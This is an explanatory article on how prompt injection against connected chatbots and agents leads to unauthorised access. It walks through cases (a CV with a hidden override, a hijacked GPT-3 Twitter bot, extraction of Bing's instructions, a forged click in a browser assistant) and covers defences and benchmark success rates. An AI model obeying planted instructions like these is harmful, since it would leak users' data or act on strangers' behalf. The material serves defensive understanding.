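# Security of AI chatbots in cloud, IoT and defence systems: how injection leads to unauthorised access

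## Connected chatbots and the meaning of injection

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue the text it receives. Early chatbots could only reply with text, but companies have since connected them to other systems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists files, email, calendars, databases, cloud services and robots among the things a model may now reach. A *connected chatbot* is one that can read from or act on other systems. An *agent* is a connected chatbot that chooses and carries out a series of such actions towards a goal.

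A chatbot that only writes text can produce wrong or offensive answers. If it can also send email or change a database, faulty text can trigger these actions, and an attacker who can influence the text can trigger them too.

### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts on the subject, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes the model's input as "literally a list of integers". From this list, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer list. A long answer takes hundreds of rounds.

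The *context* is all the text a model receives in one call. It is the only information the model has besides what it learned in training. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so in a conversation the software has to send the earlier turns again each time.

Developers usually train a model in stages, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. They first train it to predict the next token in text from the internet. At that stage, the model may well respond to a question with more questions, because one question often follows another on web pages. Developers then train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and it learns to follow instructions in the text it receives.

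Jeremy McHugh, chief executive of the AI security firm Preamble, argues in the firm's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that this later training made injection possible, because a model that only continues text has no instructions for an attacker to override. His firm sells defences against the attack, but Willison, who doesn't, reached much the same view in 2023. He argued that people want these models because they follow instructions, and that they can follow an attacker's instructions too.

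### The parts around the model

A chatbot's developer first writes instructions, often called the "system prompt", to explain what the chatbot is for and how it should behave. The software places these instructions before everything else in the context. In NIST's example, the developer tells the model that it is a helpful financial assistant and should be concise.

*Retrieval* supplies information that the model never learned or can't reliably reproduce. Before the model answers, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the context. Many products also have a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software inserts into later ones.

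The chatbot acts through *tool calls*. The model can only produce text, so it can't query a database or send an email itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, where the model can use it for the next step. NIST describes an agent as this loop repeated until the task is finished.

The software also needs a *service identity*, an account used by a program rather than a person, on each system it reaches. The account's *authority*, meaning the data it may read and the actions it may take, limits what the chatbot can do on that system. All these parts need to be examined together because, according to Natanzi and Tang, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

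### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop and types "when is my delivery due?" into its chatbot. The shop's software combines the developer's instructions, a note in memory that she prefers evening deliveries, and her question into a context. The model then produces a tool call for her open orders. The software logs in to the order database under the chatbot's service identity, runs the query and adds the record to the context.

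The record gives the item, the carrier and a note from the last driver, but no date, so the model produces a second tool call for the carrier's tracking page. That page shows the parcel at a depot, with delivery expected on Thursday. Retrieval adds a passage from the shop's help pages on late parcels. The model now has enough to write "Thursday, between two and six", and the software shows her the answer and perhaps saves a new note to memory.

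Nothing has gone wrong. But by the last step the context holds text from several hands:

| Text in the context | Who may have written it |
|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The shop |
| The question | The customer, or someone using her account |
| Notes from memory | The software, out of whatever earlier conversations contained |
| Item name and description | An outside seller, if the shop is a marketplace |
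| Delivery note | The customer, shop staff or a driver |
| Tracking page | The carrier, or anyone able to alter its page |
| Help pages | The shop, and the public if the pages carry comments |

An attacker could also inject instructions through a picture of the parcel. In October 2023 Willison described a test of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. The user asked the model to describe a picture that contained written instructions to do something else, and the model followed those instructions instead.

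### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C defines it as developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, and then treating the model's answer as if there were a firm boundary between the two.

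The article gives the example of a recruitment system in which the developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, and the software supplies each applicant's CV. One applicant has hidden a sentence in the file that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A recruiter who opens the document may see nothing odd, but the software passes all the text to the model, including the hidden sentence. If the model follows that sentence, the applicant has been able to give it instructions through the CV.

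The applicant needed no account on the recruiter's system and did nothing there except apply for a job. This makes the case an *indirect* injection, in which the attacker plants text that the chatbot later reads. According to NIST, the attacker only needs to control a resource that the system will take in, such as a document or a web page. The victim is often the person using the chatbot, in this case the recruiter, who gets a bad shortlist. The harm is mostly limited to this because the system can only score CVs. In the delivery example, a seller who planted instructions in an item description would be attempting the same attack on a chatbot that can do more.

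In a *direct* injection, the attacker types to the chatbot. An early public case involved a Twitter bot that a recruitment startup released on 15 September 2022. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to reply to any post that mentioned remote work, so strangers' posts went into the same context as the startup's instructions. Willison (2022) recorded in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that people soon got the bot to recite those instructions and threaten the president. They obtained the startup's prompt and influenced what the bot posted publicly, but there was little else to gain from it.

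Three days earlier, Willison had named the attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. He used the name for a behaviour that Riley Goodside had shown on Twitter on 11 September. When asked to translate a sentence into French, GPT-3 would follow an instruction in the sentence instead of translating it.

Others had identified the weakness before Willison. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) shows that the firm reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received an acknowledgement within half an hour, and made the report public on 22 September. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022), an outside account written for the security company NCC Group, gives matching dates and credits the May report to Jon Cefalu and the first publication to Goodside. Willison later found that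 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, had used the term "prompt injection" on 13 May 2022, and credited that user with coining it.

Preamble called the attack "command injection". One of its first tests got GPT-3 to label a sentence about a banana as false. The firm says the danger to customers was small at the time. The models had no tools, memory or internet access, so an attacker could get little more from them than forbidden text or a wrong label. Preamble says this changed in late 2023, when models became able to browse the web and use plugins.

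### Jailbreaking

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are different attacks, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to break its own content rules, for instance by coaxing it into writing instructions for making a weapon. Willison wrote in March 2024 that the damage in most cases is an embarrassing screenshot. Prompt injection is an attack on the application around the model, and its severity depends on what that application can do.

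The sources disagree on how to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison holds that an attack is prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined. Natanzi and Tang say jailbreaking can be a subclass of prompt injection or one of its goals. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct attacks but also describes indirect injections that use jailbreaking techniques. Some of the overlap is real, because many products keep part of their content rules in the developer's instructions, and a user who persuades the model to ignore those rules has carried out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

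Willison's narrower usage has a practical advantage, because a filter trained to recognise jailbreaks can miss an injection. For example, an email might tell an office assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. Nothing in it is obscene or dangerous to read, and a manager might send almost the same sentence. The email is an attack because its sender has no right to the figures, which the wording alone may not reveal.

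### Data poisoning

*Data poisoning* is tampering with the data a model learns from. The attacker acts before the model is deployed or while it is being updated, and the effect stays in the model, which may then give bad answers on one subject or misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. An injection does not change the model, so removing the hidden text from the CV and starting a fresh context returns the scoring to normal.

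Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter bot released in 2016, learned from its conversations in real time, so hostile users were in effect supplying its training data. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day, and NIST lists it as a poisoning case. The remote-work Twitter bot of 2022 also misbehaved because of what strangers wrote to it, but it only read their posts and did not train on them.

NIST considers poisoning hard in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. But it adds that developers of large models collect text from all over the web, and that a fairly small share of bad data can be enough to poison a model. Planting an instruction in one document that a chatbot will read is much easier than poisoning.

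Researchers also speak loosely of "poisoning" a chatbot's memory or the document store from which it retrieves. Natanzi and Tang complain that the word is insufficient unless one adds what has been poisoned. If the planted document contains instructions and the model follows them, the attack is an indirect injection, whatever it is called. A document that merely contains a false delivery date misleads the chatbot much as it would mislead a clerk, but it is not an injection.

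### Stolen passwords, and who may do what

An ordinary break-in often starts with a stolen password. Distinguishing two checks helps to explain how injection differs. *Authentication* establishes who is making a request, using a password, a code sent to a phone or, for a program, a secret key. *Authorisation* decides what that person or program may do. Each permission is a *privilege*, and a "privileged" account has permissions that ordinary users lack. In the shop, the customer's password authenticates her, and a rule authorises her to see her own orders. A support supervisor may have the privilege of seeing everyone's orders.

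A thief who logs in with a customer's password defeats authentication, and the shop shows the thief her orders until she changes the password. An injection can work even when every login is genuine. The customer logs in as herself, and the chatbot's service identity presents its own valid key to the database. Changing the password doesn't help because the planted text changes what a legitimate account asks for.

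Injection can also expose more data than the thief could reach with one customer's access. If the shop lets the chatbot's service identity read all orders, and relies on the developer's instructions to keep each conversation to the right customer, the database will approve a request for anyone's order. Security engineers call a program in that position a confused deputy. If the shop instead passed the customer's own authority along with each query, the database would refuse requests for other people's records, whatever led the model to make them.

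Standards bodies have not yet settled how organisations should arrange this for agents. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the centre asked industry and government how to identify, authenticate and control software that can enter company systems and act with little human supervision. It has since released a summary of the replies, and its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites further comments with no closing date.

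## Whether a model can tell instructions from data

Controlling a chatbot's account carefully would matter less if the model could reliably recognise a stranger's instructions and ignore them. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases for which engineers found a complete remedy. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to assume a similar remedy for prompt injection exists or soon will, though the name makes that assumption easy.

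He argues that SQL injection happens when a system treats data as instructions, and that engineers fixed it by making the system keep the two apart. A language model has no built-in way to do this, because it takes in everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as fully. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he doubts that any repair will make a language model immune. Developers therefore have to reduce the risk, and keep models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

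### How databases separate commands from data

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose staff at the online shop can look up orders by surname. The simplest program pastes whatever they type into the middle of a command:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Khan'
```

The command asks for the item in every order under the name Khan. The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends, which works until someone looks up a customer named O'Brien:

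```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark, so it reads the name as "O" and the rest as part of the command. The rest isn't valid SQL, so the database returns an error. But if an attacker puts valid SQL after the apostrophe, the database will run it. David C notes that one harmless-looking field on a web page can let an attacker copy or change the whole database, or run code on the database server.

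A parameterised query leaves a gap where the name should go:

```
SELECT item FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the name separately. While the gap is still empty, the database works out which table to search, which column to compare and what to return. It then fills the gap and treats its contents as a value, not as part of the command. It compares "O'Brien", apostrophe included, with the surnames in the table. If someone types an entire SQL command as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that surname and finds none.

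This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so the programmer needn't guess what an attacker might type, and repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances. David C gives a comparable hardware example, a feature of ARM processors that tags each area of memory with its purpose and enforces the separation.

The remedy only works where programmers use it, and for years many didn't. David C says SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protection. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, a news report on his warning, lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that decade. Better defaults followed, and the attack is now rare on websites, so the first part of the argument holds. David C fears that companies are now building language models into most applications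 just as carelessly, and this time they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt later.

### What has no equivalent in a model

In the recruitment system that scores CVs, the model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one list of tokens. It has no separate stage that fixes the task from the developer's instructions and rules out further instructions before the CV is processed, so any word in the CV can affect the answer.

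Products add special tokens to mark where the developer's instructions end and the user's message begins, and the software can prevent outsiders from entering those tokens. The tokens resemble the question mark in the database query, but the database's code enforces the separation, whereas the model has only learned from many examples to treat text after a token differently. This learned behaviour has exceptions that nobody can list in advance.

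Even if the markers worked perfectly, the model would still have to judge whose requests count and for what. The recruiter supplied the CV so that it would influence the score, and in many tasks outside text should influence the chatbot's actions too. If a user asks her chatbot to deal with the requests in her inbox, the emails are both data and a list of things to do, so a chatbot that treated them purely as data could not do the job. It should act on a colleague's request to move a meeting, but not on a stranger's request for the sales figures.

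So David C is right about how current models work, but a model might still learn to distinguish instructions from data. Models learn the difference between French and German from examples and rarely confuse the two, though nobody builds that distinction in either. The main objections to his argument are that a learned distinction might be good enough. He replies that such measures try to "overlay" a distinction on a technology that lacks one. That is a good reason not to expect a guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often a well-trained model will fail. His argument also covers only today's models, so a future design might still handle instructions separately.

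### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to give instructions from some sources priority over others. Typically the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and the model is trained not to follow instructions in retrieved documents or tool results. The training examples contain conflicts between these sources. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to do something else, and the training rewards the model for writing the summary and ignoring the instruction.

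OpenAI generates many of these conflicts automatically. It trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red produces injections, and OpenAI trains its main models to resist them while still completing the user's task. Without the requirement to complete the task, a model could resist every injection by ignoring all instructions in documents, but it would fail users who asked it to follow the installation steps in a software manual.

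OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report it published when it released the model, states that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Successful attacks therefore fell from about 38 in every 1,000 to about 2. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' direct attempts to override the developer's instructions.

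These are large improvements, but GPT-Red supplied attacks for both Astra's training and its tests. TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

Ranking is also weak when a single source contains text from several people. In the delivery example, the order record holds the shop's own data and an item description written by an outside seller. If the model ranks the whole record as a tool result, it gives the seller's words the same rank as the shop's. Similarly, a note in memory may look like the chatbot's own record even though it repeats something from a stranger's web page.

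### Marking and detecting outside text

A developer can have the software mark outside text before adding it to the context, which takes little effort and doesn't require retraining the model. The software might put a label at the beginning and end of each document, with an instruction that everything between the labels is data. David C cites Microsoft research in which several ways of marking data made injection harder, and says that even simple XML tags, the paired labels common in web documents, can help.

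Ordinary software applies the labels, so it can do this every time. But the labels become tokens in the same list as everything else, and the model may still follow instructions in the text between them. The software also has to identify which text comes from outside. It can easily mark a web page, but may be unable to determine whether a delivery note came from shop staff or a customer.

Developers also try to detect injections. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. More advanced detectors look for text that resembles an injected instruction, whatever its wording. The AI company Anthropic runs detectors of this kind, which it calls probes, on tool results before its Claude models act on them. The probes stop many attacks, but some still succeeded in Anthropic's own tests.

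Published defences have repeatedly failed against attackers who adapt to them. A model can score well against a fixed set of old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the design of a test matters as much as the score.

### Attack success rates in late 2026

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Developers also report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which is usually higher.

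The most useful common test is Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injections. Gray Swan, a security firm that develops tools for attacking models in tests, built it with Britain's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Gray Swan ran the tests, and the developers published the results.

Gray Swan held public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models, then removed duplicates and kept the attacks that worked well across models. The edition that Anthropic used for its Claude Fable 5.1 system card, in September 2026, has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if the model does serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making an unintended payment. OpenAI reports results on 1,810 attacks from the same series of competitions.

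| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with a single attempt. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison fell between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The comparison is approximate because the companies tested with different safeguards on. Anthropic turned off its special protection against injection but kept its general filters, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

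Attackers' success also varied by type of task. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer through its screen, in 0.3% of coding cases, and never where it used other tools. The success rate also depends on the edition of the benchmark. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reported a rate of 2.0% on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's rate was 4.8%.

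Another OpenAI test shows a clear difference between model generations. OpenAI gave models a browsing task in which they would find a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. It had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

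In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a company that sells protection against attacks on AI systems, reports higher rates for some of the newest models. The company added attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using methods its researchers had found in real products. The rates, with 95% margins of error, were 2.4% (±2.2) for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% (±2.9) for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% (±3.8) for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% (±4.2) for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rate was 15.2% for Meta's Muse Wonder and 91.4% for xAI's older Grok 4.5.

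PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable, and it chose attacks that work on current models. Even so, its results and the developers' both show that the leading models resist most attacks but fail on some. The margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so this test can't establish which of them is safer.

### Has a newer model solved the problem?

The strongest claim for the newer models concerns chatbots that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's July test, in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The older Claude Opus 4.8 failed in one scenario under the same protection.

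The result of zero is partly due to that protection, which combined the probes with a separate filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. When Anthropic switched both off, 3.70% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and 11 of the 129 scenarios had at least one success. This is still far better than Opus 4.8's 31.5% and 81 scenarios.

A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. If attackers could succeed in 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). The test makes a much higher success rate unlikely, but it can't show that the rate is zero. This calculation only covers scenarios and attacks like those in the test.

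Anthropic's coding tests show how much a better attacker can change the result. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. It gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In July, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. For the September system card, Gray Swan also ran a stronger version, which it had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks:

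| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

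The percentage is the share of attempts that succeeded, and the figure in brackets is the number of scenarios with at least one success. All figures are for models that reason before they answer. Probes greatly reduced the share of successful attempts against most models, but with 200 attempts the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario.

Anthropic calls this a stress test and does not expect such rates in practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

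The September figures also cover more than one model. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as a possible cyberattack, the product passes it to the older Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests to Fable 5.1 in the stronger test. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That result gives some support to the view that new models have solved the problem, but the 2,826 are not a random sample. The filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 would answer, and those it passed to another model may have been harder. The customer also gets whichever model answers. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports successful attacks on both the models themselves and the older model behind them.

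Newer models resist known attacks far better than David C's argument alone might suggest. But a model that one attacker rarely fools can be fooled often by a better one, which could not happen with a parameterised query. On present evidence, his doubt that prompt injection can be completely cured still stands, though the remaining risk varies greatly between models and tasks.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

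An attacker who fails can often try again. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, we can multiply the chances of failure. All *n* attempts then fail with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model resists 99% of attacks, so that *p* is 1%, the chance that it resists 100 attacks in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This chance first exceeds 50% at the 69th attempt.

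If *p* is only 0.1%, the attacker's chance of success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. When *p* is small, this chance depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *n*, so an attacker facing a model ten times as resistant needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That extra resistance is valuable when each attempt costs money or risks discovery, but much less so when a program can send thousands of messages for almost nothing.

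Real tests often depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that older model as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. From the first figure, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% with 100, which is far too high. Claude Opus 4.6 departs from it even more. VentureBeat reports that when this model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, whereas the formula predicts that level by the eighth.

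The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attacker has a 10% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the average rate is still 1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the easy scenario but nowhere else, so the success rate across scenarios is about 10%, not the 63% the formula predicts. Such differences between scenarios always make the result lower than the formula predicts, because extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded or never will.

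The July coding test of Opus 5 shows the same effect. If the 0.56% success rate had applied equally to all 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each should have produced a success in about 27 of them, but Shade succeeded in 13. The average is therefore of limited use to the owner of a particular chatbot, which may resemble one of the 13 or one of the rest.

Attempts also aren't independent if the attacker learns from each refusal and improves the next attempt. A calculation based on the first attempt will then underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. David C expects that an attacker will usually have to refine an attack, and advises developers to log failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early. If the defender then blocks the attacker, later attempts cannot succeed.

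The attempts can target different people. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email containing a hidden instruction to a thousand inboxes, where chatbots will summarise it. If each chatbot has a 1% chance of following the instruction, the attacker will take over ten of them on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, at least one success is almost certain. But many of the chatbots may run the same model with the same settings and respond to the email in the same way. In the extreme case, the attack has a 99% chance of failing everywhere and a 1% chance of succeeding in all thousand inboxes.

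## When a hijacked chatbot gives unauthorised access

An attacker who takes over a chatbot gains unauthorised access only if the chatbot may read or do something that the attacker may not.

### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. The name comes from a 1970s mishap at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy recounts the mishap in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calling his account "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

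Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. A customer could choose a file where the compiler would write notes for finding errors. The compiler also kept statistics in a protected directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the notes. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills.

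The access check worked as designed, because the compiler was allowed to write in that directory. The operating system had no information that the compiler was writing there for a customer. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and "no way to keep them apart".

When a chatbot logs in to a database under its own service identity, the database checks the chatbot's account, not the person who will benefit from the request. An injected request therefore passes the same check as a legitimate one.

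Tymshare's engineers could have made the compiler reject certain file names, but they would have had to update the list for every new sensitive file, and some people had good reason to write in that directory. Instead they let the compiler specify whose authority it was using for each request. A request to write to the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and Hardy came to prefer *capabilities*. A capability both identifies a file and gives permission to use it, so a customer who passes one to the compiler can't grant more access than the customer has. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks.

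Both of Hardy's remedies require the program to identify whose authority a request should use. A compiler's programmer knows which lines of code write statistics and which write the customer's notes. A language model is not divided this way, so the ordinary software around it, which tracks who has logged in, has to attach the right authority to each request.

### What the attacker gains

Let *C* be the set of things the chatbot may do and *A* the set of things the attacker may already do. The most the attacker can gain is

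*C* \ *A*

which means everything in *C* that isn't in *A*. Each item combines an action with the thing it affects, such as "read record 217" or "change the address in record 217". David C advises developers to estimate the impact of an injection in much the same way, by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the chatbot's tools.

Suppose a broadband company has 40,000 customers and a helpdesk chatbot whose service identity can read all their records. Each customer is allowed to see only their own. The developer's instructions tell the model to look up only the logged-in customer's record, but the database doesn't enforce this. A customer who hijacks the chatbot can therefore gain access to up to 39,999 other customers' records. A supervisor who is already allowed to read every record would gain no further access from the same attack.

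An outsider without an account is not authorised to see any records, so can gain unauthorised access to all 40,000. The outsider might plant text in an email that the chatbot reads while helping a customer. To obtain the records, the outsider also needs an *outward channel*, which is a way for the chatbot to send information somewhere the attacker can read it. The dishonest customer doesn't need one, because they can read the records in the chatbot's answer.

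The company could instead have the database apply the logged-in customer's own authority to every query:

| Attacker | Most records gained if the chatbot can read all of them | Most records gained if the customer's authority applies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer typing to the chatbot | 39,999 | 0 |
| Outsider whose text enters one customer's conversation | 40,000 | 1 |
| Supervisor who may read every record | 0 | 0 |

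Passing on the user's authority protects customers from each other, but the outsider can still obtain a customer's record if her own chatbot reads the planted text.

The number of records or permissions an attacker gains doesn't measure the harm. A single record may hold the address of someone hiding from a violent relative, and permission to issue refunds could be worth more to a thief than thousands of names.

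### Four conditions for escalation

An injection leads to unauthorised access only if hostile text reaches the model's context, the model follows it, the chatbot has authority that the attacker lacks and wants, and nothing stops the action. The helpdesk chatbot that can read every record meets all four conditions if an attack on its model succeeds. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, but some are much easier to remove than others.

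The company can keep out some hostile text by not letting the chatbot read incoming email. This blocks the outsider who relied on email, but not the dishonest customer, because the chatbot's purpose is to answer customers' messages.

The chatbot's operator can choose a model that follows injected instructions less often. If the model follows 1% of them, 99% of attempts fail, but one that succeeds can still reach all 39,999 records.

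If the chatbot has no authority to read other people's records, it may still follow the attacker's instruction and request one, but the database will reject the request. The attacker can perhaps make the chatbot give a false answer, but can't get the record.

Finally, software can stop or slow the action. If it limits each customer to 20 records an hour across all conversations, copying 39,999 records would take one customer about 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The limit doesn't prevent the first theft, but it gives the company time to notice. An employee who approves each lookup could prevent even the first theft, if they check whose record it is.

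The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of three chances: that the text reaches the context (*r*), that the model follows it once it is there (*f*), and that nothing stops the resulting action (*s*). For the dishonest customer, *r* is 1. If *f* is 1% and a safeguard misses one bad request in ten, the result is

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one success in 1,000 attempts. If each success exposes every other customer's record, the average loss is about 40 records per attempt. In practice, 999 attempts would obtain nothing and one would obtain everything. Halving *f* halves the average loss, while applying the customer's own authority reduces it to zero, however often the model fails.

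### Leaked instructions, shared files and a forged click

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people extracted the developer's instructions from two chatbots in 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat revealed its rules and its codename, "Sydney", and Snapchat's My AI revealed its content filters and the limits on its personality. The companies had meant to keep this information private, but neither chatbot had to use an account on another system to provide it, because the instructions were already in its context. The injections succeeded and caused minor disclosures, but neither chatbot acted as a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

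That judgement would change if a developer had put a password in the instructions, because a reader could then use it to log in elsewhere. The paper also describes working agents that list their tools, with full documentation, and demonstrate calling them when asked. An attacker only learns what *C* contains from a list of tools, but a demonstration may already use it.

Suppose an employee asks her office chatbot about pay rises, and it answers from a spreadsheet of everyone's salaries. Someone in personnel had shared the folder with the whole company by mistake. The chatbot searched with her authority, so *C* \ *A* is empty and she could have opened the file herself. The fault is in the sharing rule and nobody has tricked the chatbot, so a model more resistant to injection would give the same answer. The company needs to correct the folder's permissions, although without the chatbot she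 might never have found the file.

The sharing error would also make a later injection worse. If a stranger's email got her chatbot to send the spreadsheet out of the company, the chatbot would be a confused deputy, and the stranger could get the salaries only because of the sharing error.

A confused deputy attack can also work without prompt injection. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Anthropic had written the task itself, so the model had no hostile instruction to recognise. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high, or critical if the user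 had allowed the assistant to act without asking.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, a thief used a chatbot's connections to steal data from hundreds of companies without hijacking the chatbot itself. The chatbot, Drift, is owned by the sales software company Salesloft and talks to visitors on companies' websites. Many of these companies had connected it to Salesforce, the cloud service where they kept customer and support records. The connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service access another without a person's password.

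Salesloft hired Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. They then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) environment, obtained customers' OAuth tokens and used them to read the customers' data. None of the steps Mandiant lists is a prompt injection.

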